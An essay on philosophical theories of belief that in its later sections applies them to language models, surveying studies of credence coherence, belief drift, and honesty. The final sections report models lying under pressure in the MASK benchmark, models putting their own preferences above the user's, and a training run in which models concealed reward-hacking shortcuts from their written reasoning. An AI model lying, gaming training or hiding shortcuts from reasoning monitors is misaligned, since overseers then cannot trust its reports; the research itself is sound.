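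He also imagines the reverse case, someone whose architecture is as similar as possible to Trina's but who would happily buy the dungarees. It would be odd to insist that this person finds them hideous. This case is less persuasive, because something must make the two people react differently, and a representationalist can say that it is a belief one of them lacks.

### Which representation sent Cynthia to the fridge?

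Schwitzgebel's other argument for dispositionalism is that its main rival says too much about the mind. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, attributes four theses to the "industrial-strength" representationalism of Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum:

- *Presence*: normally, someone who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in their mind.
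- *Discreteness*: with rare or brief exceptions, that representation is either there or not there.
- *Kinematics*: rational actions come from beliefs and desires interacting causally because of what they are about.
- *Specificity*: each action comes from activating a particular set of stored representations and not others closely related to them.

*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) raises three problems for this picture. One is the problem of causal specification. Cynthia wants a beer and gets up to fetch one. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, but also that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and that there is probably beer where her roommate usually puts it. If nine features of such a sentence can vary, such as the place, the brand and the number of bottles, and each has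 ten possible values, there are a billion (10⁹) candidate beliefs. Cynthia would agree with any of them without seeming to work anything out.

Presence implies that Cynthia has a billion representations of the beer. Kinematics and Specificity imply that some exact subset of them, whether one, 37 or 814,406, became active and got her off the couch. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no fact about which subset it was, just as no single sentence gives the one correct cause of the First World War. If someone says that Cynthia got up because she thought there was beer in the fridge, it would be absurd to correct them because a brain scan had found only a representation of Lucky Lager in the fridge door.

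A representationalist could replace the billion sentences with one detailed map of the fridge. But a map implies many things that its owner doesn't believe. For example, someone who knows no geometry can have a map with a triangle on it and no belief about the sum of its angles. A map that detailed also wouldn't fit into working memory, so Cynthia could use only part of it, and we would have to ask which part. It is also hard to say where the map ends. Cynthia believes that the fridge contains ketchup, that the fridge is near the kitchen table, and that the table came from Ikea. If each of these beliefs has its own map, the original problem returns. If one map covers everything she believes, it is active whenever she thinks, and it no longer makes sense to talk of retrieving one belief instead of another.

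Part of the problem is less serious than it looks, because we can often find out which information made a difference. Cynthia may still get up if she hears that her roommate has swapped the Lucky Lager for another brand, but she will stay where she is if she hears that the beer is all gone. So her getting up depended on there being beer in the fridge, not on the brand, and we can learn this without examining her brain. But this test identifies a belief by what Cynthia would do in other circumstances, as dispositionalists do. It doesn't tell us whether her mind contains a sentence about beer, a map of the fridge or something else.

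Representationalists usually avoid the billion representations by distinguishing core beliefs, which people store, from tacit beliefs, which they can quickly derive. Schwitzgebel calls the difficulties with this distinction the problem of tacit belief. Even if Cynthia stored only 1% of her beliefs about the beer, she would have ten million representations of it. This definition of tacit belief also seems too broad. Anyone who knows the rule about digits that Schwarz taught his daughter can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most of them had no belief about 112 until they added its digits. And if someone's stored beliefs contradict each other, everything follows from them, so that person would tacitly believe everything. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can answer this last point because people who keep contradictory beliefs in separate fragments don't normally reason from both at once.

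It is also unclear how to find out which beliefs are core ones. Response times might help, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that people may take longer to retrieve an old password than to judge something nobody has stored, such as whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that we could separate the effects of storage from everything else that affects response times, such as how long it takes to understand the question.

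The problem of indiscrete belief is about gradual change. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, describes forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it easily, later he could only recognise it, and eventually he could do neither, but there was no moment when he stopped believing it was the man's name. A representationalist can say that he kept the representation but gradually lost access to it.

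This answer seems less natural for beliefs that form slowly, such as a child's belief that objects still exist when they are out of sight. Developmental psychologists disagree about when children acquire it. Those who favour an early age tend to reject some tests as too demanding, while those who favour a later age tend to reject others as too easy. If the belief is a cluster of dispositions that a child acquires unevenly over months or years, equally good tests should give different ages.

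### Real patterns and a common currency

Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that talk of beliefs can be more than a convenient fiction even if beliefs have no matching internal structure. His main illustration was the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some groups of squares, called gliders, keep their shape and move diagonally across the grid. The rule doesn't mention gliders, and the grid contains only squares, but someone who knows about gliders can predict a great deal without working out what each square will do. For Dennett, a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the facts more briefly than by listing them one by one, even if the shorter description contains some mistakes. He thought beliefs were patterns of this kind in people's behaviour.

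To apply this standard to Andy, suppose we record 100 of his responses, each of which fits either a north–south or an east–west road. A complete list takes 100 binary digits. If he always acts as his two-row table predicts, we need only two digits, one for each row. If there are exceptions, we can number the responses and list the ones that don't fit, which takes seven digits for each exception and another seven for the number of exceptions. With five exceptions, the description takes 2 + 7 + 35 = 44 digits, less than half the length of the list. With fourteen, it takes 107, which is longer than the list. A more efficient code would allow more exceptions. This is one way to weigh a table's simplicity against its accuracy, which Elga and Rayo's two requirements leave to judgement.

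Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. So belief attributions are more than a fiction because they describe real patterns, but there may still be no single correct account of what Andy believes.

Another reason to leave out the architecture is to compare believers whose architectures differ. Elga and Rayo describe a cantina that serves drinkers from many alien species. We might want to say that two drinkers both have the information that the back door leads to an alley, although their minds work in completely different ways. A notion of information that is neutral about architecture can serve as a "common currency" for such comparisons. It would also let us say that one drinker told the other about the door, which is hard to describe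 if nothing in the second mind could count as the belief in the first. The bookseller who may print on demand is another example of this neutrality.

This shows that a neutral notion of belief is useful, but human beliefs may still have a definite structure. Elga and Rayo call questions about architecture tremendously important and set them aside only because their project is different.

### What dispositions leave unexplained

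Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a theory of belief has to account for what psychologists have discovered about belief. They call their view psychofunctionalism because it uses those discoveries to determine which mental representations count as beliefs. Some of its claims are surprising, such as Mandelbaum's claim that someone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even while rejecting it as obviously false.

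One of their main examples is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Students spent an hour on boring tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenters then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to 5. The average was 1.35 for those paid $1, −0.05 for those paid $20, and −0.45 for students who hadn't told the lie. If rewards simply made people like things more, the $20 group should have given the highest ratings.

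Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by the same kind of unconscious reasoning that is supposed to make recruits like the Marines more after a painful initiation. A student who had lied for only $1 could keep believing he was a good person by deciding that the tasks really had been fun, whereas a student paid $20 had a good excuse for lying. If this is right, the change in attitude depended on how several beliefs fitted together, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't see how a list of dispositions could explain it.

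The evidence for this kind of effect is weaker than it once seemed. In a related experiment published by David Vaidis and colleagues in 2024, students at 39 laboratories wrote essays against their own views. Those who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds more than those who had less choice, but they didn't.

Even if the effect is real, a dispositionalist can accept the explanation. "People who believe they lied for no good reason tend to come to believe that what they said was true" is a generalisation about what whole people believe. To count it against dispositionalism, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have to show that it holds because of stored representations. They point out that the reasoning seems to be unconscious. In a similar experiment, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they had ranked about equally, and then rank them all again. They tend to rank the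 chosen item higher and the rejected one lower the second time, even if they have amnesia and can't form new explicit memories. This suggests the reasoning doesn't need conscious recall. But Schwitzgebel's stereotypes already include dispositions to draw conclusions, and he doesn't require a person to notice every step.

Their other detailed example is about the form of a belief. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs sort cards faster and with fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, even though both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the second group's belief about the task contains the word "not" twice, so the group must take time to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before placing each card. They think a dispositionalist should expect the two groups to perform equally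 well, because a disposition to sort the black cards is the same disposition however we describe the cards.

This last step seems wrong. The groups differ in many dispositions besides where they put the cards, such as how they would repeat the instructions and what they would say to themselves while sorting. A dispositionalist can therefore distinguish the two beliefs. But we still need to explain why one group is slower, and the form of what they have in mind is a good explanation. This may not tell us much about stored beliefs, since the participants were following an instruction they had just heard. Someone who noticed that the cards in question were all black could speed up immediately.

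Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also mention the sleeper effect, in which a claim that people at first reject because of its source becomes more convincing over time. They ask how a disposition could get stronger if nobody exercised it. But dispositions often change without being exercised. A rubber band left unstretched in a drawer gets more brittle each year because its material changes. This is a good answer for the dispositionalist, but it relies on what underlies the disposition.

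### Do dispositions cause anything?

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. The same complaint is a common one against dispositional accounts of belief, which seem to name the effect and not its cause. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum develop a more careful version. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to fetch beer doesn't get anyone off the couch without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation. The dispositionalist then has several options:

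- Identify the cause with a brain state. But no single kind of brain state seems to correspond to a particular belief, so we would have an enormous list of alternatives with nothing in common.
- Identify it with a psychological state. The best candidate is a representation, and the dispositionalist has then accepted the rival theory.
- Deny that beliefs cause anything. But then it is hard to see how believing P and "if P then Q" could lead someone to believe Q.

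Schwitzgebel compares this objection to insisting that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise we couldn't causally explain extraverted behaviour. Something inside people makes them extraverted, but it need not be a switch, and being an extravert doesn't consist in having one. Similarly, something inside Cynthia explains why she went to the fridge. A dispositionalist can allow that it might be a representation of beer, but doesn't define belief as having such a representation.

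Molière's joke also depends on the power having only one effect. But "Andy points along the road because he believes it runs north–south" implies that he will also look across the road for the sunset and avoid the outdoor tables along it when the wind is from the north. So it explains something about his pointing by connecting it to other things he does, though it doesn't describe a mechanism.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this concedes too much. They hold that the best explanation of the facts about belief determines what beliefs are. If representations provide that explanation, a dispositionalist can't admit this and still say that belief is something else. The argument is strong if we only want to explain how human beings think, but weaker if we want to explain what the drinkers in the cantina have in common, because representations that work like ours may not be part of the answer.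 Their view also makes belief depend on human quirks, so an alien who gave up false opinions without any of our discomfort might not count as having beliefs.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to reconcile the two views. If a representationalist says that a person has a stored representation of beer in the fridge whenever they have the right dispositions, then the two sides don't disagree about how the mind works, and "representation" is a misleading word for the dispositions. If the representationalist instead makes a definite claim about the mind's architecture, that claim is more likely to be false. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the architectural structure that everyone has when they believe that their daughter is at school.

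### Does a surface phenomenon count as real?

Philosophers who agree that belief is a surface phenomenon disagree about how real it is. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Krzysztof Posłajko argues that beliefs exist but are not real. He means that we can truly say what people believe, but the people who believe a given claim don't form a natural kind. Members of a natural kind have a lot in common besides the features we used to group them, so studying some of them tells us about the rest. A 2025 special issue of *Studia Semiotyczne*, also titled *Unreal Beliefs*, is devoted to debating the book.

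Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, compares believers to heads of state. Many people really are heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to keep track of them, but there is little to discover about heads of state in general, because some have almost no power and others are close to being dictators. Similarly, Posłajko concludes that we can infer very little about a man from his belief that the sea is cold, since he may refuse to bathe or may plunge in to show his fortitude.

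This conflicts with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view that psychologists have found many surprising generalisations about belief, but the conflict is smaller than it seems. The generalisations describe how people acquire and give up beliefs, whatever those beliefs are about. They could all be true even if people who believe that the sea is cold have little in common.

Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, replies that if social practices are enough to make beliefs exist, they are enough to make them real by Posłajko's own definition. According to Posłajko, Curry's reason is that correctly attributing beliefs to each other lets people make many successful predictions. Posłajko thinks it allows few, because even our simplest beliefs lead to very different actions depending on what else we believe and want. Curry may be right about beliefs that fit into a rich social role, such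 as a religious creed, while Posłajko may be right about beliefs such as how warm the sea is.

Posłajko and Schwitzgebel also disagree about what ordinary people mean by "belief". Posłajko thinks we tend to assume, mistakenly, that beliefs are stored inside us and cause our actions. His main evidence is that we say people act as they do "because" of what they believe. Schwitzgebel answers that "because" needn't introduce a hidden cause, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. He thinks the ordinary notion of belief contains conflicting strands, and that we can choose which to develop. Posłajko still prefers the causal reading, since it gives "because" the same meaning in psychology as elsewhere, though he admits that neither side has a quick argument for its view.

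Curry (2023) argues in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* that dispositionalists can't say where one belief ends and another begins unless they appeal to something deeper, such as psychofunctionalism, or adopt interpretivism, on which what people believe depends partly on how we interpret them. Cynthia, for example, has a single set of dispositions that fits both "there is beer in the fridge" and "there is Lucky Lager in the door". Schwitzgebel thinks it is enough to say that we can describe the same dispositions in many ways, as we can sketch a complicated shape in more or less detail. That seems good enough for Cynthia, but it is less satisfying when we want to know whether Andy has two beliefs about one road, because the number of beliefs would then depend on how finely we chose to describe him.

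Curry also suggests a way for both sides to be right. According to a summary from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2017), his dissertation distinguishes the attitudes ordinary people attribute to one another from the cognitive states that some scientists call beliefs. If these are different things, evidence about the cognitive states doesn't show that the ordinary attributions are false.

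### Three demands on internal structure

Between the two sides is the position that an indexed attribution needs something inside the person to explain why their behaviour differs between contexts, but doesn't need a separate store for each context. To assess it, we have to distinguish three demands that someone might make:

- *Mechanism*: something in the person produces the pattern.
- *Matching*: this mechanism has parts that correspond to the beliefs we attribute.
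- *Isolation*: the person can use and revise one of these parts without affecting the others.

In the bookseller's case, the first demand is only that the seller has some way of supplying books. Matching also requires a copy or file for each title, and isolation further requires that the titles be kept in different buildings. Customers can tell from prompt deliveries that the seller has some method, but not which one.

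The demand for a mechanism is hard to reject. Suppose Andy knows nothing about London, and an accomplice tells him through an earpiece where to point and which way to walk. His responses would fit the two-row table perfectly, but the beliefs about Charing Cross Road would be the accomplice's. A dispositionalist can say that Andy lacks the right dispositions, since he would be lost if the earpiece failed, and that he lacks the right experiences too. But he lacks them because the source of the pattern lies outside him.

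Dispositionalists can accept this demand. Posłajko discusses two versions of dispositionalism that Brice Bantegnie regards as realist. On one, lawlike generalisations hold the dispositions together. The other adds that the dispositions have an underlying basis, and the earpiece is a reason to prefer it. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser finds a use for such bases even in behaviourism. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want, and what a desire leads them to do depends on what they believe, so attempts to define either by behaviour seem circular. The standard solution is to describe these states together, as whatever states are related to each other and to behaviour in certain ways. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use this solution too if they may refer to the causal bases of dispositions, without having to say what those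 bases are like.

Matching is a much stronger demand, and an indexed attribution can be true without it. Suppose that, as in Johnston's version of the case, a turn in the railway line misleads Andy. Suppose too that he has only one map of the area, which shows how the road lies relative to the shops and the square but has no compass directions. He adds north from his sense of direction, which differs by a quarter-turn when he arrives by train. He will then give all ten of the responses in his table. It is true that he takes the road to run north–south when he comes by train and east–west when he walks, but he works out its direction each time and has no stored representation of either claim.

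| What Andy might have | Mechanism | Matching | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map without compass directions, and a sense of direction that the train upsets | Yes | No | No |
| Two memories of the road in one store, which different surroundings bring to mind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two stores, each with its own memory of the road | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence that people think with structured representations doesn't establish matching. In one experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A "3" shown too briefly to notice then made them quicker to respond to an "8", but an "8" didn't make them quicker to respond to a "3". This suggests that they applied the rule automatically and only in the right direction. But Andy could use structured representations for his map and his sense of direction and still have none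 that meant "the road runs north–south". Horowitz (2025), in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, separates structure from content more radically. He thinks that successful belief attributions reveal the mind's logical structure, but that no state in the mind has the content we attribute.

Isolation is a stronger claim still, and representationalism doesn't require it. Beliefs can be stored representations however the storage is organised. So even if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have refuted dispositionalism, Andy might have two memories in one store.

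Andy's access table is the same in all three cases, but only in the first would a straighter railway line make his behaviour consistent without teaching him anything new about the road. If he has two memories in one store, a question that brings both to mind should let him compare them, whereas with two isolated stores he could correct one and leave the other unchanged.

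## Whether one belief can predict what a language model says and does

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks one. It acts when other software carries out commands in that text, such as a search or a purchase. The same model can put the chance of an event at 60% when asked for a number and then turn down a bet that would be good at that probability. As with Lewis and Jack, we can ask whether one belief explains both responses or whether we have to say what the model believes relative to each request.

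Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models sixteen requests about the same matter and checked whether a single number, representing a degree of belief, could predict the responses. In Elga and Rayo's terms, each request is an elicitation condition, and the question is whether one credence is enough for all sixteen rows of the access table. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether language models have beliefs. They start from a view they credit to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. They then measure how good the predictions are.

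### Sixteen questions about one patient

They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- *Kidney disease.* The model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf.* In this game, most players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf. The model reads the transcript of a game between language models, as one player saw it, and judges whether a particular other player is a werewolf.
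- *Forecasting.* The model reads about two conditions in a social science experiment and judges which one produced the higher average result.

Three of the sixteen prompts ask how likely something is. For a patient, the model gives a probability, picks one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and picks one of five ranges of probability. The other thirteen prompts ask for a yes-or-no decision. One simply asks whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve combine four levels of risk with three wordings. At one level, the wordings are:

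- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

These are the same rule for anyone who maximises expected value. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet has an expected gain of 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. The thresholds for the other three levels are 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

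Smolin and Wilder suppose that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no prompt, they link it to the choice by

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case in a domain. Because β has to be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The chance of "yes" reaches 50% when logit(*z*) equals −α/β, so that point is the prompt's threshold, and β measures how sharply the choice changes around it. Suppose the threshold is 20% and β is 3. The model then says yes 83% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 8% of the time when *z* is 0.1. With a β of 0.5, the figures are 57% and 40%, and knowing *z* is not much use. A further formula makes the probabilities that the model reports vary around *z*, which puts *z*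 on the same scale as those reports.

The restrictions on the formula matter more than its details. Thirteen yes-or-no responses can form 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns. If we could link *z* to choices in any way we liked, we could assign a value of *z* to each pattern, and a single number would "explain" anything. A model with a fixed threshold for each prompt and no randomness can produce only 14 of those patterns, one for each number of thresholds *z* can pass, from 0 to 13. Wilder argues more generally in *do llms have beliefs* that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences, so we need some standard of rationality. Egan asked for the same kind of limit on fragments.

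Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β mainly from about 64% of the cases and kept 20% to test the formula. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

The predictions were scored by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that they put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in responses. They scored much lower for less capable models, whose chance of saying yes rose with *z*, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

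In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for all three wordings instead of fitting each prompt separately. They also built the instructed threshold into the formula and predicted decisions in a wording or domain left out of the fitting. For the most capable models, the ordering was still nearly perfect and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. This is good evidence that one credence can stand in for most of the table, at least for these models and these decisions. In the best models, the probability a model reports when simply asked for it gives over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together.

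### Why a second number didn't help

If a model used one belief about a patient when reporting a probability and another when betting, its bets would agree with each other more closely than its reports could predict. A second hidden number could then capture what the bets had in common. Smolin and Wilder fitted a version with two hidden numbers to all nine models in all three domains, predicting each response from the other fifteen, and the accuracy hardly changed. A more flexible curve linking *z* to the responses made no real difference either. The variation that the single number left unexplained therefore seems to have had little pattern.

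This result is more interesting for the weak models, because predictions about the strong ones had little room to improve. The weak models were inconsistent, but attributing a second belief to them didn't make them easier to predict. They seem more like someone who points in a new direction every minute than like Andy, with his two maps of Charing Cross Road.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the decisions contained information about the real outcome that *z* left out. The patient D.F.'s posting contained extra information of this kind, because it tracked the slot's true angle much better than anything she said about it. A language model's decisions would contain it if, among patients with the same *z*, the ones it chose to screen were more often ill. The most capable models' decisions contained little extra information, less than 5% on average in relative terms.

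### Conflicting answers from one underlying state

The model described earlier reports a 60% chance and refuses a bet. If the bet gains 2 points or loses 1, its expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the model should accept. Taken at face value, the refusal implies a credence below one third. But if the model accepts every such bet when it reports at least 70% and refuses the rest, one number predicts both its reports and its bets, even though they conflict whenever the reported probability is between one third and 70%.

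Smolin and Wilder think that the weaker models' responses to different wordings sometimes reflect a shared state, expressed on a different scale for each wording. For example, these models often said yes only at higher confidence when the prompt described a bet. That could be risk aversion, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational. The strongest models were largely free of such effects.

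For the weaker models, then, "one belief" means one ordering of the cases from less to more likely, not one set of probabilities that fits everything they do. This use of the word seems reasonable because, if a model applies the same extra caution to hundreds of bets, it is simpler to say that the model has one belief and an odd way of betting than to give it a separate credence for each bet.

### What the sixteen prompts leave out

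Every prompt contains the full description of the case and names the event being asked about. The prompts therefore vary what the model has to do with its information, while the cue for recalling it stays the same. Similarly, Jack would look coherent if every question gave him both Beatrice Ogden's name and her apartment number.

Coherent responses wouldn't show that a model has one store of information either. Two stores with copies of the same medical facts would produce the same judgements about a patient, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect fragments to contain copies. Each prompt also includes the patient's profile, so the model doesn't need to keep any belief about that patient between prompts. It may instead form its judgements each time it is prompted.

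Models do answer inconsistently across other pairs of tasks. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but nobody can sensibly assert. They asked the models what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and separately what state of mind a speaker who said something would be in. When a speaker's evidence showed that it was raining but she believed it wasn't, the models answered that she could say only that it wasn't raining. Yet when given the odd sentence, they attributed it to a speaker in exactly that state. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the models were recalling a rule about this well-known paradox instead of working out what a speaker would say. An access table would need separate rows for speaking and for interpreting.

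### Bets against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. In one test, they checked whether models revise their probabilities correctly. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a company will miss its sales target, and rates a profit warning as four times as likely if the company will miss the target as if it won't. After a warning, the odds of a miss should rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, which is a probability of 63%. If the model gives 40% when asked directly, its answer is 23 percentage points too low. In the paper's tests, the average gap between the stated and correct figures was as much as 30%.

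They also found that models' actions often didn't fit their beliefs. On a betting market, models often didn't bet in the direction their beliefs supported. A model that thinks an event is 70% likely should be glad to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it happens. Caution could explain why a model declines the ticket, but not why it bets against the event. Models were also moderately inconsistent in how they responded when a user challenged an answer. These inconsistencies appeared even in strong models that were accurate or well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely turn out to be true.

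These results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they appear to. Pal and colleagues compared actions with what the stated beliefs imply, whereas the main version of Smolin and Wilder's test allows a different threshold for each prompt, so a model can pass even if its bets are bad given the probabilities it states. The tests of updating also measure a different ability, since a model could report and act on the same probability at every moment and still change it by the wrong amount when it learned something.

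Capability probably explains part of the difference too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) examined models with only their initial training on text, from five families, and found that the larger and more capable ones revised their probabilities more coherently. Smolin and Wilder found a similar trend for decisions.

The findings still partly disagree. Pal and colleagues found these problems in strong models, but the most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's later paper passed even the version of the test that built in the instructed thresholds. If that result extends beyond single decisions, a model such as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine they tested, should mostly bet in the right direction on a market. Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions and leave other kinds of task to future work.

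### Beliefs that move during a conversation

A model's degree of belief can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. Reports also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. So two responses may differ because the model reached different conclusions on different occasions, which makes it less clear whether the believer is the model, a single conversation or a persona the model adopts.

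Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied larger changes of this kind. They asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also measured behaviour by giving a model a task and a choice of tools, then having another model, GPT-5-mini, judge which position its choice implied. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for instance, would count as supporting veganism.

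Some models debated moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests with another model, or read ten rounds of its arguments for one side. Others read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did research online, and answered 51 survey questions about subjects such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | After debate: stated position | After debate: behaviour | After reading: stated position | After reading: behaviour |
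|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

One-sided persuasion changed 72.7% of GPT-5's stated positions but 43.3% of its behaviour. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of conversations with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversations got longer. Schwitzgebel expects something similar in people, whose dispositions may change at different speeds in response to the same evidence.

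Geng and colleagues say that shifts in behaviour often reflect shifts in stated belief, but that the two are partly misaligned. We can't tell from the percentages alone how closely they are connected. After debate, GPT-5's two rates of change were 54.7% and 40.6%. If both measures covered the same questions, it changed only its answer or only its behaviour on at least 14.1% of them (the difference between the rates, if the changes overlapped as much as possible) and at most 95.3% (their sum, if the changes never overlapped). To narrow this range, we would need to know for each question whether the model changed its answer, its behaviour or both.

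A shift in a model's position isn't a fault in itself, since good arguments ought to change minds, and it isn't fragmentation in Schwarz's sense if an ordinary change of belief explains it. Oddly, though, a new conversation with no stored memory of the old one starts from the original position, because talking to a model doesn't normally alter its trained parameters. One belief may predict both words and actions reasonably well within each conversation, but a description of the model across conversations has to specify which conversation each belief applies to.

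### When the mismatch isn't in the beliefs

A person who says one thing and does another may be lying, and so may a language model. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test to separate dishonesty from error. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to deceive, if it also answers related questions consistently. A model is inaccurate if this belief is false, and it lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true.

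The test has 1,500 examples. In each, a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. When the neutral answers are inconsistent or the model doesn't know, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief, so its statement can't count as a lie. They build the intention to deceive into the situations rather than checking for it. Among ten prominent models from early 2025 or before, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

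Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models are more coherent, because a model can have a stable belief and say the opposite for a reason. It may need a fairly stable belief to do so reliably.

Someone who favours indexed attributions could object that the model isn't lying, because the pressure changes which information it uses. Ren and colleagues cite the models' later reports that they had lied. But the friend who went to check email in the power cut also admitted afterwards to having known better, and that was a lapse. A better test would be to state the true figure in the same prompt that creates the pressure. The reminder should prevent a lapse, but a lie should persist until someone removed the reason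 for it.

A model may also have a clear belief but fail to apply the rule it was given. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is often informative, but that they keep answering even when the heavy penalty for a wrong answer makes it better to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. A model that answers anyway needn't have a second, more confident belief, because it may just be strongly inclined to answer.

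A language model may also be following its own preferences. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Khurram Yamin and colleagues worked out which preferences best fit models' stated beliefs and decisions together, and found that the models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of using the ones the user had specified. If we assume that a model has the preferences specified in the prompt, we will blame its beliefs for choices that come from its own preferences.

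Training can also create a mismatch if it changes what a model writes without changing what it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on this written reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, ways of scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. Words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

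If the 26% is an increase in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

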